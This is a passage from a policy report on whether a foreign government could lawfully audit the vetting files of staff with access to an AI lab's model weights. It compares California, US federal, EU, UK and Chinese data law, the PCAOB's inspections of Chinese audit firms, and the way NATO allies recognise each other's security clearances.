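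The case of Linwei Ding, one of Lyons' examples, shows how far an employer could investigate. Ding was a Google engineer convicted of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Lyons says that he openly pitched the stolen chip designs to investors in China as his own company's advantage. Under ICRAA, Google's own staff could have searched for those pitches without his permission, because an investor pitch is not one of the listed public records. If they had found one, the exception for suspected wrongdoing would probably have let Google hire outside investigators without telling him.

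The act therefore discourages foreign-influence checks more than it prevents them. This still matters because outside firms often have language skills and databases that a lab lacks. According to the 2010 text in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), a lab that breaks the rules owes each person the greater of actual losses or $10,000, plus legal costs, though the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. For forty people, that minimum comes to $400,000, which a frontier lab could easily afford. The lab might worry more about a lawsuit that brought an assessor's reasoning into open court.

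The SL5 draft would have labs rescreen people every 13 to 18 months, which may also be difficult under California law. A 2019 state bill (reproduced by LegiPlex, 2019) proposed letting employers obtain one authorization for ongoing reports. Its text called the change "necessary", which suggests that its sponsors did not think the act clearly allowed this.

One cautious lab might respond by keeping its checks in-house and writing down as little as possible, and another by not asking about foreign contacts at all. A foreign auditor would have trouble telling the two labs apart, because both files would contain little.

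If a full report on a researcher exists, California law lets the investigating firm release it on her written instructions, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.12*. She can also pass on her own copy. The other permitted reasons for the firm to release a report include a court order and an employment decision, and a foreign government's interest in a lab is neither. The lab has less freedom to share the report than she does, because the act requires the firm's customers to certify that they will use a report only for its stated purpose. California's general privacy law, which has covered employees' records since 2023, would also require the lab to tell staff what it collects about them and what kinds of recipients get it.

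If all forty agreed, the foreign government could probably get their outside reports, but not the notes from the lab's own security team. The people with the most to hide would also have the most reason to refuse.

Washington could make it easier to create these files. Lyons wants Congress to override the California act and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to certain procedural requirements for defined sensitive AI jobs. It also points to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026, which told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help, including with vetting. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access.

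These changes would probably improve the vetting, but none would let a foreign auditor read more. An override could remove the researcher's right to a copy, which gives her the easiest lawful way to share the report. If the file moved to a federal agency, the US Privacy Act and secrecy rules would govern it instead.

### What may leave the United States

If the forty do agree, the lab's lawyers then turn to a federal rule on sending Americans' personal data abroad, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025). The Justice Department (DOJ) issued the rule, often called the bulk-data rule, in January 2025. It is aimed at six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and also covers companies and people tied to them.

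The rule's main limit is that it applies only above certain quantities of data, except for a special category of government-related data. DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* sets a separate threshold for each type of data. The table applies these thresholds to a request for files on the lab's entire staff, on the generous assumption that all 5,000 count as "US persons".

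| Type of data | Rule applies above | Would files on 5,000 staff exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | Yes, but a lab has no reason to hold any |
| Other data of this biological kind | 1,000 people | Yes, but again a lab has no reason to hold any |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprint or face templates | 1,000 people | Yes, if the files include data from the door-entry system |
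| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Yes, if the lab tracks staff phones or laptops |
| Health | 10,000 people | No |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people | No, unless the files also cover the finances of more than 5,000 relatives or others |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people | No, unless the average file identifies more than 19 other people this way |

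Names linked only to addresses, phone numbers or birthplaces do not count as linked identifiers, so a vetting file's ordinary list of relatives and referees adds little to the total.

When a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest threshold among them can bring the whole set under the rule. A database with fingerprints, debts and passport numbers for all 5,000 people would therefore be bulk data. If the lab removed the fingerprints and any location data, the lowest remaining threshold would be 10,000, and the database would fall below it. Encrypting the data or removing names would make no difference, because the rule also covers encrypted and anonymized data.

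The foreign government asked for only sixty files, which is below every threshold. Transfers between the same two parties count together over twelve months, but a lab would need very high turnover for the auditor to review files on even a hundred people with access to model weights in a year.

The bulk-data rule also classifies people differently from export law. Under the bulk-data rule, a Chinese citizen living in the United States is normally a US person, so she counts towards the thresholds. The deemed-export rule might well treat her as a foreign person. An Irish citizen in the Dublin office doesn't count towards the bulk-data thresholds.

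Even a request for all 5,000 files might fall outside the rule, which covers data brokerage and agreements with vendors, employees or investors. DOJ defines brokerage as selling data, licensing access to it, or a "similar commercial transaction". A lab that showed files to a government inspector for nothing in return would not obviously be doing any of these. DOJ gives the example of an American institution that does medical research in a country of concern without any brokerage or covered agreements, and concludes that the rule does not cover the research. The rule might apply if the foreign government offered the lab something valuable in return, such as access to its market.

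If a lab paid an auditing company from a country of concern, the arrangement would be a vendor agreement. If it involved bulk data, the lab would have to meet federal security requirements meant to stop the company from accessing that data, which it would need for the audit.

The quantity thresholds do not apply to government-related data, which includes sensitive data marketed as concerning current or recent federal employees or contractors. A lab with defence contracts should therefore be careful how it describes its staff to anyone paying for the data.

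The exemptions make the rule even less of an obstacle to an agreed audit. One, in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.504*, covers official US government business, including transactions under a contract "or other agreement entered into with the United States Government". CustomsMobile's *Subpart E—Exempt Transactions* lists another for transactions that federal law or international agreements require or authorize. If the United States had signed an agreement on auditing labs, a lab that followed it would very likely be exempt.

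Friendly governments face fewer restrictions. Selling bulk data to a buyer in France, for example, is lawful if the contract forbids the buyer from reselling it to a country of concern, according to CustomsMobile's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern*. Wiley Connect's *March Privacy Forecast* explains that a separate 2024 statute restricts data brokers that sell or otherwise trade Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A lab is not normally a data broker, but a background-check firm that sold reports directly to Beijing might be.

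### Dublin: why permission is not enough

The eight Dublin files fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers much more than the California act because it governs almost anything a lab does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it or letting someone read it. The lab needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 for each use, and Articles 9 and 10 add stricter conditions for much of what a vetting file contains.

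Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sex life, among other things, unless an exception applies. Debts, travel and nationality are not on the list, but a vetting file can easily reveal listed facts indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law under which the authorities published officials' declarations of private interests. It held that Article 9 applied to the names of the officials' partners, since a name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Similarly, a file that records a researcher's relatives in Tehran and her yearly trip to a religious festival could reveal her ethnic origin and religious beliefs.

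The exceptions to Article 9 of the GDPR include explicit consent, duties under employment law, and substantial public interest. The last two must rest on EU or national law, so an order from a foreign government would not satisfy either one. Article 10 allows the use of criminal records only under the control of a public authority or where EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards.

As a result, the Dublin files may contain less than the San Francisco ones. The questionnaire in the SL5 draft follows the form for American security clearances, which asks about mental health and police records. The lab would have to cut it heavily before using it in Dublin, unless Irish law gave the lab a basis for asking those questions. For criminal records, an employer may find it safest to record only that it saw a satisfactory certificate on a certain date. That note would be enough for an auditor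 who checks whether the records are complete, but not for one who assesses whether the employer judged the candidate's history well.

Asking the eight for permission, as the lab's lawyers did in San Francisco, may not work under the GDPR. Consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, and she may withdraw it at any time. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to what their employer wants, because the employer controls their pay and promotion. Anyone who refused would also stand out in a group of eight. Even valid consent from an employee would not cover the relatives and referees in her file, who have their own rights.

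EU privacy regulators are even more sceptical of consent when a foreign state asks for the data. *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, say that consent will usually be inappropriate where the use of the data relates to the exercise of official powers, and that this applies "all the more" to public bodies from outside the EU.

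Under Article 48, a foreign court judgment or official decision requiring someone to hand over personal data can be recognized or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement. The European Data Protection Board reads this as covering any official request, whatever the foreign authority calls it and whether or not that authority can punish a refusal. The Board also includes every way of making the data accessible, so the lab could probably not avoid the rule by letting a foreign inspector read the files on a screen in Dublin.

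Under Article 48, a lab may still answer a foreign request voluntarily when no treaty applies, provided it passes what the board calls a two-step test. It needs a legal ground under Article 6 for disclosing the data and a separate ground under Chapter V, the part of the GDPR on sending data outside the EU. The foreign request itself does not count as either ground.

Without a treaty, the Article 6 step is hard. Apart from consent, the most plausible ground is the lab's "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the rights of the people in the files. The European Data Protection Board accepts this ground for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional cases. In one earlier situation, it found that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. A lab's interest in continuing to sell in the verifying state looks no stronger. The board also says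 that a company cannot use this ground to store data unrelated to its own business in case law enforcement requests it. A lab has its own reasons to vet people, but it might be unable to rely on this ground for extra facts collected only to satisfy a foreign auditor.

Chapter V of the GDPR offers three routes for sending personal data to another country. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that the country protects personal data well enough. Britain, Japan, South Korea and some others have one, but China does not. Some of these decisions cover only companies, so a foreign ministry might fall outside them. The second route is a set of binding safeguards, which for a foreign authority would usually mean a treaty. The third is the exceptions in Article 49, including one for important reasons of public interest. The European Data Protection Board reads these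 exceptions narrowly, as mainly for occasional transfers rather than regular ones such as those for a yearly inspection.

The foreign government might instead ask the parent company in San Francisco to get the files from its Dublin subsidiary. This would make little difference, because the European Data Protection Board treats sending files from an EU subsidiary to its American parent as a transfer that needs the same two grounds. The GDPR's protections are also meant to follow the data if the parent passes it to another country. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $400 million for a lab with $10 billion in revenue. The risk of such a fine gives a lab a much better reason to refuse than anything in the California act.

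### What a treaty with the EU would have to promise

A suitable treaty would solve most of these problems. If it obliged labs to answer requests from the verifying state, that obligation could serve as the Article 6 ground. If it only permitted them to answer, they might rely on the public interest instead, provided that EU or national law recognized the task. The treaty could also satisfy Chapter V if it included the right safeguards.

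Most legal assistance agreements let one government request information from another, and under those the lab should normally refer the foreign authority to the Irish government. The European Data Protection Board knew of few agreements that let a foreign authority request information directly from a private company. Its one example, a protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, was not yet in force when the board wrote.

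The board wants such a treaty to give people protection "essentially equivalent" to what they have in the EU. Among other things, the two sides would have to:

- give the people in the files rights that they can actually enforce;
- limit further sharing of the data, including onward transfers;
- add protection for sensitive data;
- provide independent supervision and a way for people to seek redress.

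For vetting files, the limit on sharing would matter most. The auditor could not tell its own country's intelligence service about a researcher's debts or her brother's job. The host state would need some reason to believe the auditor would obey this limit, and the researcher would need somewhere to complain if it didn't. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data to companies in the United States, a friendly democracy, because American surveillance law went too far and gave Europeans too little redress. A verifying state with a large intelligence service and weaker courts would find it harder to meet the court's standard.

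The EU also cannot waive every protection by international agreement. In 2017 the same court blocked a planned agreement to send airline passengers' records to Canada, partly because it would have allowed the transfer of sensitive data without a sufficiently solid reason. Negotiators had agreed on the text, and the European Parliament had asked for the court's view before deciding whether to approve it. The court might well also block an agreement to hand over whole vetting files, with their interview notes and medical history.

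Governments could avoid some of these privacy restrictions by dealing with each other directly. The European Data Protection Board notes that national-security exchanges between authorities usually fall outside the GDPR. Ireland could perhaps inspect the eight files under its own law and tell the verifying state what it found, but the verifying state would then rely on Irish inspectors instead of its own.

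### London: a law that ministers can relax

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, including Articles 9 and 10, but dropped Article 48. The doubts about employee consent apply there too. The lab still needs a legal ground for giving the twelve London files to a foreign authority, and another for sending them abroad. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general test for transfers has been whether protection in the other country is "not materially lower" than in Britain, which is meant to be slightly more flexible than the EU's standard.

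In Britain, anyone may ask an organization for a copy of the data it holds about them, but the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime for a lab, as an employer, to require its staff to request their own police and health records and forward them to the auditor.

The British government has more room than the Irish one to allow an audit. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lifts many privacy rules, including those on transfers, where this is needed to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate as evidence of that need. The lab would still need a lawful basis for the disclosure, and someone could challenge the certificate in a tribunal. But if ministers thought that a mutual audit protected British model weights, they could probably remove most of the obstacles without waiting for a treaty with detailed privacy terms. They would still have to be willing to let a foreign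 state see the files.

### What the lab could send back

The lab could answer part of the letter at once by sending its written vetting policy from all three offices. The policy contains no personal data, so privacy law would not prevent this. An audit of the policy could go ahead without a treaty or anyone's consent.

An audit of records mostly needs redaction. The lab could prepare a table with one row for each of the sixty people, using codes instead of names and showing only the date each step was completed. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone, but an intelligence service has better means than most recipients. Because only eight people work in Dublin, a job title and a start date might be enough to identify one of them from a public profile. The lab could reduce the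 risk by combining the three offices in one table, leaving out job titles and giving only the month of each check. It would also need to give the auditor a way to confirm that the rows matched real files, which would be much easier to arrange under a treaty.

An audit of judgments requires more than redaction, because the auditor needs the very details that a redacted file leaves out. In San Francisco, voluntary permission could open some reports now, and an act of Congress implementing an international agreement could open the rest. The bulk-data rule would hardly matter for sixty people. London would depend mainly on ministers. In Dublin, a treaty could probably authorize an inspector to open a particular file when there was a stated reason and an independent body to supervise her. Routine access to all eight files, sensitive details included, is the closest thing here to an absolute barrier,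 since the Court of Justice could block it even if both governments had agreed. (A fourth office in Shanghai would bring in Chinese data-export law as well.)

None of this would help with a check that the lab never recorded. The verifying state could ask for a treaty requiring labs to record their checks and ask the same questions in every office. California's procedures would then need an exception, and Ireland would need a law allowing a private employer to ask its staff about matters that Articles 9 and 10 normally put off limits. Legislators might find that harder to accept than the audit, because it would mean collecting more information about their own citizens for a foreign government to check.

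## Chinese secrecy law and the US inspection of audit firms

China has let a foreign regulator read protected records at least once. In autumn 2022, after about fifteen years of American requests, it allowed US inspectors to examine the files of accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. It had previously refused on grounds of secrecy and national security. Those files concerned company accounts rather than anyone's loyalty, but China would probably give the same reasons if a foreign state asked for an AI lab's vetting files.

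### What the inspectors read

The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Any firm that audits such a company must register with the PCAOB and accept inspection, even if it operates abroad. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the work papers and interview the accountants.

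Work papers are the auditor's record of what it checked and why it was satisfied. According to the law firm Freshfields, they generally include ledgers, lists of transactions, ownership information, and the evidence behind the auditor's view of management's estimates. The inspector reads them to decide whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. A foreign inspector of vetting files would also be reviewing another professional's judgment, in this case whether an assessor had enough evidence to clear a researcher.

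### Why China refused

The PCAOB had sought access to mainland firms since 2007, according to Posner's *Time Running Out Under the HFCAA*, which summarizes a 2022 speech by YJ Fischer of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong before losing access there after 2010.

Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022) describes the Chinese rules behind the refusal. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) required foreign regulators to get approval for any on-site inspection. Chinese officials had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulators had to rely on the results of a Chinese one. A 2019 amendment to the Securities Law barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and barred anyone from giving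 them documents about securities business without the CSRC's consent. The National Law Review warned that partners in accounting firms who complied with an American request risked prison.

The two governments tried to settle the matter twice. A 2013 memorandum covered sharing information for enforcement cases but left inspections unresolved. In 2016 the PCAOB began a pilot inspection of one mainland firm but could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and redacted others, citing sensitive information or state secrets.

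Chinese officials denied that they were refusing access. The CSRC's chairman, Yi Huiman, told Caixin Global (2020) that China could provide work papers through cooperation between regulators if the exchange followed its security and confidentiality rules. He called joint inspections common international practice. The dispute was over who would read the papers first. In its 2021 report, quoted by Flook in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, the PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before it could. If the host state reviews a file first, an inspector can't easily tell whether anything removed was a real secret or evidence of a bad audit.

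The PCAOB had meanwhile reached agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some of which faced similar legal restrictions. Fischer also doubted that secrecy was a good reason to refuse, because information about national defence should not be in an auditor's files.

### How Congress raised the cost of refusing

For years China faced few consequences for refusing the inspections. American investors bore most of the risk because they relied on audits that no US inspector had examined.

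The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed in December 2020, shifted much of the burden of blocked inspections to Chinese companies. If a foreign authority's position prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from fully inspecting an audit firm for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the securities of companies that used that firm. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that China was preventing full inspections. It counted 15 affected audit firms, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Under the three-year rule, trading bans could have begun in 2024, but Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

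The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) concludes that the act probably prompted China to make a deal. The timing fits, since the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March 2022 and the CSRC began helping with its document requests in April, months before the agreement. China also had a lot to lose, because the American stock market was 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined.

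In her speech that May, Fischer suggested that China could withdraw companies whose records were too sensitive from American exchanges and let the rest comply. On 12 August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The two governments signed their agreement two weeks later. Orrick's *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation* (2022) reports suspicions that the withdrawals helped make the agreement possible, though the CSRC said the companies had acted for business reasons.

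### The agreement of August 2022

The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. The two sides' descriptions of it differ on almost every step.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting China | The two sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| Getting the papers | Inspectors see complete work papers, with no redactions | The CSRC obtains the papers and passes them on |
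| Personal data | View-only, but inspectors may keep what they need to support their findings | The two sides agree on how to use and protect it |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Later use | The PCAOB may give the information to the SEC, including for enforcement | Chinese data laws govern access and transfer |

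The PCAOB then tested the agreement, according to its own account (PCAOB 2022). It chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and didn't tell the firms or the Chinese government of its choice until after the signing. It began with five audits and later added three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork.

The PCAOB deliberately chose from the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open to inspection, including those of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service noted in September that the first batch included no company managed by the central government. Both may be true, because local governments in China also own large companies.

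More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks and read thousands of pages. Orrick attributes the location partly to Hong Kong's easier Covid entry rules. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a Chinese requirement that kept the inspectors at a distance and gave Beijing more control over what they received. The records had to be brought to Hong Kong, and the South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

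The PCAOB says the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. For "Restricted Data", which includes information that identifies individuals, inspectors used a view-only procedure that the SEC's *Statement of Protocol* says the PCAOB had used in other countries. Under this procedure, inspectors read records under controlled conditions and normally leave without copies. The American side had kept an exception for material it needed to support a finding. The PCAOB tested whether it could take documents away by requesting one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and it received both on time.

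It is less clear how the personal data was handled. CSRC's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022) mentions "proper treatment" of such data under the agreement but doesn't explain what that involved. It also confirms that the documents came through the Chinese regulator and that Chinese officials took part in the interviews. According to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, the SEC had said that investigators could question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts. An official's presence might not bother an accountant explaining how she checked an invoice, but it would probably bother a lab employee asked whether her employer had skipped security checks.

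China can still protect secrets despite the ban on redaction. Davis Polk notes that the CSRC gave listed companies the main responsibility for information security and expects them to help decide whether anything they give their auditors contains state secrets. A careful company can therefore keep a secret out of the work papers, so inspectors can read every page without seeing it.

A lab could do the same by storing its counterintelligence notes outside the vetting file. But the PCAOB's method offers some protection against this, because its inspectors treat missing evidence as a failure by the auditor. If inspectors of vetting applied the same standard, a lab that emptied its files would fail the inspection unless it showed them the notes.

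### What the inspections found, and access since then

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking its inspections, which reset the countdown to a trading ban. It published the first inspection reports in May 2023. Thomson Reuters reported that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. By the PCAOB's definition, such a deficiency means its staff believe the auditor failed to obtain enough appropriate evidence to support its work, but it does not prove that the company's accounts were wrong.

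The PCAOB inspected eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, so its findings are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general. It called these early findings typical of a first inspection in a new country. The findings are better evidence about access, because inspectors probably would not have found serious problems in seven of the eight audits if China had arranged for them to see only good work. But the results embarrassed two accounting firms, not the Chinese state, so they do not show how China would react to an inspection that embarrassed the state.

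The PCAOB then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the PCAOB also permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies.

A PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget says that inspectors have now covered every mainland and Hong Kong firm that currently audits US-listed companies. Some people in Washington doubt that the access is as good as it looks. In February 2026, more than three years after the PCAOB declared its access complete, Paul Atkins, chair of the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, told a Senate committee that the board's new members would examine whether that access was "robust". He had no findings to report. *US SEC's Atkins says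 PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

### Chinese law and a lab's vetting files

Suppose a foreign government asks to see the vetting files of the sixty people at a Chinese lab who have access to the model weights. The securities rules would not apply to most of these files, but three broader laws could.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids organizations from giving personal information stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies the same rule to data of any kind. A redacted table of dates and codes might escape Article 41 if nobody could identify the people in it, but Article 36 would still cover it. Neither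 law defines "law-enforcement body" precisely, so an arms-control inspectorate could argue that it isn't one, but a lab would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking the Chinese authorities.

The employee's permission does not change either rule. A lab in Dublin could at least look for a lawful way to answer a foreign request voluntarily, while a lab in Shanghai would need official approval first. Moving the files to Hong Kong would not help, because the Data Security Law also restricts transfers there, according to the Congressional Research Service.

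The State Secrets Law, which China revised in February 2024, matters if the lab does classified work or the authorities have classified part of its research. It sorts employees whose posts involve secrets into three grades (core, important and general) and requires employers to vet them before appointing them. These employees need official permission to leave mainland China, and the authorities must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security. Restrictions on travel and new jobs continue for a period after employees leave these posts.

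This law would make it easier to audit the rules, because the verifying state could read in a public statute that vetting is compulsory for these posts. It would make the rest of the audit harder. A file that describes someone's secret work may itself contain state secrets, in which case the people who handed it over could face criminal charges. The Hong Kong arrangement would also complicate interviews. Chinese law treats a trip there as leaving the mainland, so an engineer in a core post would need an official's permission to meet the inspectors.

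Chinese officials can permit exceptions to all of these restrictions, and the PCAOB case shows that they sometimes will. A Chinese court is very unlikely to block a treaty on vetting files that both governments wanted, as a European court might, so most of the difficulty is persuading the leadership. If Beijing did agree, a lab in Shanghai might be able to open its files sooner than one in Dublin.

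### What would play each part for AI labs

The threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies wanted American capital and their government wanted them to have it. The United States might use access to advanced chips or cloud computing as similar leverage. It could copy the structure of the 2020 act, with a specialist body that reports every year on whether a country is blocking inspections and a penalty that follows automatically. But Washington already restricts many chip sales to China, which leaves it fewer sales to threaten to cut off.

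China would find it harder to pressure American labs, which mostly do not offer their models there. It would have to threaten something the US government cares about, such as supplies of rare-earth metals. In a mutual agreement, either state could also deny access to its own labs' files if the other did so first. That threat works only while both states value the agreement more than their secrecy.

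The United States would also give up more by agreeing to reciprocal inspections of AI labs than it did with audit firms. The CSRC says that the 2022 terms bind both sides equally and allow each to inspect in the other's territory. Few American companies list their shares in China, so Washington gave up very little by accepting those terms. An equal right to inspect AI labs would let Chinese officials read about the debts and relatives of American researchers.

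The difference in the records is harder to overcome. Winston & Strawn quote a CSRC official who defended the agreement by saying that work papers "generally do not contain state secrets, individual privacy" or other sensitive information. He could not have said that about vetting files, in which nearly everything would be Restricted Data. Personal data made up a small part of what the PCAOB's inspectors read, and they mostly did not need it.

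View-only inspection would protect a vetting file less well than it protects accounts. An inspector can't memorize a company's ledger but can easily remember that a particular engineer has gambling debts. The procedure seems better suited to an audit of records. If a lab sent a coded table of dates, inspectors could choose some rows themselves and check them against the real files, with the answers covered.

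The rule on what inspectors can do with the information they collect would also need to change. China accepted that the PCAOB could pass what it learned to the SEC, which punishes companies and auditors. Inspectors of an AI lab might pass a vetting file to an intelligence service that wants to recruit the person it describes, so a host state would probably insist that they pass on only their conclusions.

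AI labs have no good equivalent of delisting from a stock exchange. When PetroChina delisted, it stopped raising money on the American stock market, so the SEC had less reason to care about its audits. A lab that withdrew from inspection would still hold weights that someone could steal, and the verifying state probably most wants to check the lab with the most sensitive work. A lab could withdraw safely only by giving up its weights or moving them to a lab that accepts inspection. It might instead put its classified projects in a unit with separate staff and leave that unit out of the agreement, provided that nobody in the unit could access the weights the agreement covers.

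The PCAOB also started with a reliable list of audits to choose from, because companies that sell shares in the United States must publicly file their accounts with a report from their auditor. The verifying state, by contrast, would have only the lab's word that sixty people had access.

The PCAOB inspected only accounting firms, and China did not agree in 2022 to let foreign inspectors judge the work of its government bodies. If a state security agency had vetted the researcher, a foreign inspector who reopened her file would be judging that agency's work.

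## Security clearances accepted without the file

Allied governments routinely rely on each other's vetting without reading the files behind it. When a British engineer needs to see NATO secrets, Britain vets her and issues a certificate, which NATO accepts. A verifying state could likewise ask the host government for a certificate, without the file, for each of the sixty people with access to a lab's weights. The host state would find this much easier to accept than an inspection. Whether it should satisfy the verifying state depends on what a certificate establishes and what that state could do if one turned out to be wrong.

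### Who decides

An American company can sponsor an employee for a clearance but cannot grant one. She fills in the SF-86 questionnaire, and investigators from a Pentagon agency check her answers against police, credit and government records. For the higher levels they also interview her and people who know her. A government official called an adjudicator then makes the decision.

The adjudicator works from SEAD-4, the criteria that Just Security suggested labs could adapt. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, issued these criteria as the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They list 13 areas of concern, including foreign influence, debt, sexual behaviour, drug use and misuse of computers. For each area, they give facts that raise doubt and facts that reduce it. A researcher's brother in a foreign ministry could count against her if he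 gave that government a way to put pressure on her. The relationship might matter little if she had deep ties to the United States and his job made pressure unlikely.

The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how long ago something happened, how old the applicant was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. There is no scoring system, so the adjudicator makes what the guidelines call a common-sense judgment. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

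Someone who loses a clearance can usually appeal within the executive branch, but outsiders have little power to change the decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that even a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A foreign inspector who reopened these cases would have a power that American judges mostly lack.

### Why the file stays closed

The government keeps the investigation file. The lab that sponsored a researcher normally learns whether she is eligible and at what level, but not what the file contains, such as a former landlord's comments about her.

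The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to disclose such a record without the person's written consent, unless an exception applies. One exception covers "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance and that fit its purpose in collecting the information. The Pentagon's standard list of routine uses has included disclosures to foreign security authorities under international agreements. The act protects mainly US citizens and green-card holders, so it does little for a researcher on a work visa. If Washington wanted to show files to a treaty partner, the act would probably delay it but not stop it.

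The researcher could also request her own file and pass it on. But the agency may remove classified material and anything that would identify a source who was promised confidentiality. Her copy would have gaps in the parts of most interest to a foreign auditor.

Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. SEAD-4 lets an adjudicator count counterintelligence information against someone, even if it is classified. Suppose American intelligence intercepted a call in which a foreign diplomat mentioned the researcher. Anyone who read about the call in her file would learn that the diplomat's phone was being monitored. Even a clean file can help a foreign service with an agent inside the lab, by showing that the agent's last review found nothing. The theft of millions of American clearance records, discovered in 2015, suggests how valuable such files are to a foreign service.

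Opening the files could also make the vetting worse. Colleagues and neighbours might say less to an investigator if they thought another government would read their answers.

### One engineer's visit to NATO

Suppose a small British software firm wins a contract to maintain a system at a NATO site in Belgium, and the engineer it wants to send has no clearance.

1. Her employer applies for one. The UK government's *Industry Security Notice Number 2014/03* (2014) told firms without a security clearance of their own to apply directly to the government's vetting service, then based in York.
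2. The vetting service investigates her under British rules, and a British official decides.
3. If the answer is yes, the government issues a certificate.
4. The security office at the NATO site receives the certificate with a request for the visit. It checks that the level and dates are right and that she needs to see the material.
5. On the day, a guard compares her passport with the request and gives her a badge.

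The site hosting a cleared visitor learns very little about her. The Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office's *Certificate of Security Clearance*, an older American form, has spaces for her full name, date and place of birth, nationality, employer, the purpose and length of her visit, and the certificate's expiry date. NATO certificates also give the highest classification level she may see. The site's security office does not learn about her debts, her relatives or the official's reasons for clearing her.

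A standard certificate also does not show whether the decision was close. SEAD-4 allows American agencies to clear people who do not fully meet the standards, as long as they record an exception.

| Exception | What the agency accepted |
|---|---|
| Waiver | A serious problem that would normally rule the person out, because the benefit of clearing her clearly outweighs the concern |
| Condition | A problem that she can only partly resolve, in return for extra measures such as closer monitoring or regular financial statements |
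| Deviation | A significant gap in the investigation, such as six months of recent history that nobody covered, or no interview with her |
| Out of scope | An overdue reinvestigation |

Agencies record these exceptions in government databases, so another American agency asked to accept the clearance can look up the exception and may refuse because of it. A foreign government that receives a certificate would normally not know about the exception.

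EU institutions get only slightly more information. When the secretariat of the EU's Council hires someone who will handle secrets, her home country investigates her and reports whether it knows of anything against her. If the report is unfavourable, the secretariat can ask for clarification, but the home country provides only what its own law allows.

Bilateral security agreements work similarly. Each government recognizes the other's clearances and usually promises to tell the other if it withdraws one it has granted. The method also extends beyond allies. An older version of NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* included separate clearance forms for people from non-NATO countries.

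### How allies check each other

NATO supplements certificates with inspections. Every member must have a National Security Authority, an office responsible for protecting the alliance's secrets on its territory, and the NATO Office of Security periodically inspects these national arrangements. Security staff from the Council of the EU make similar assessments in member states, but jointly with the national authority and with its agreement.

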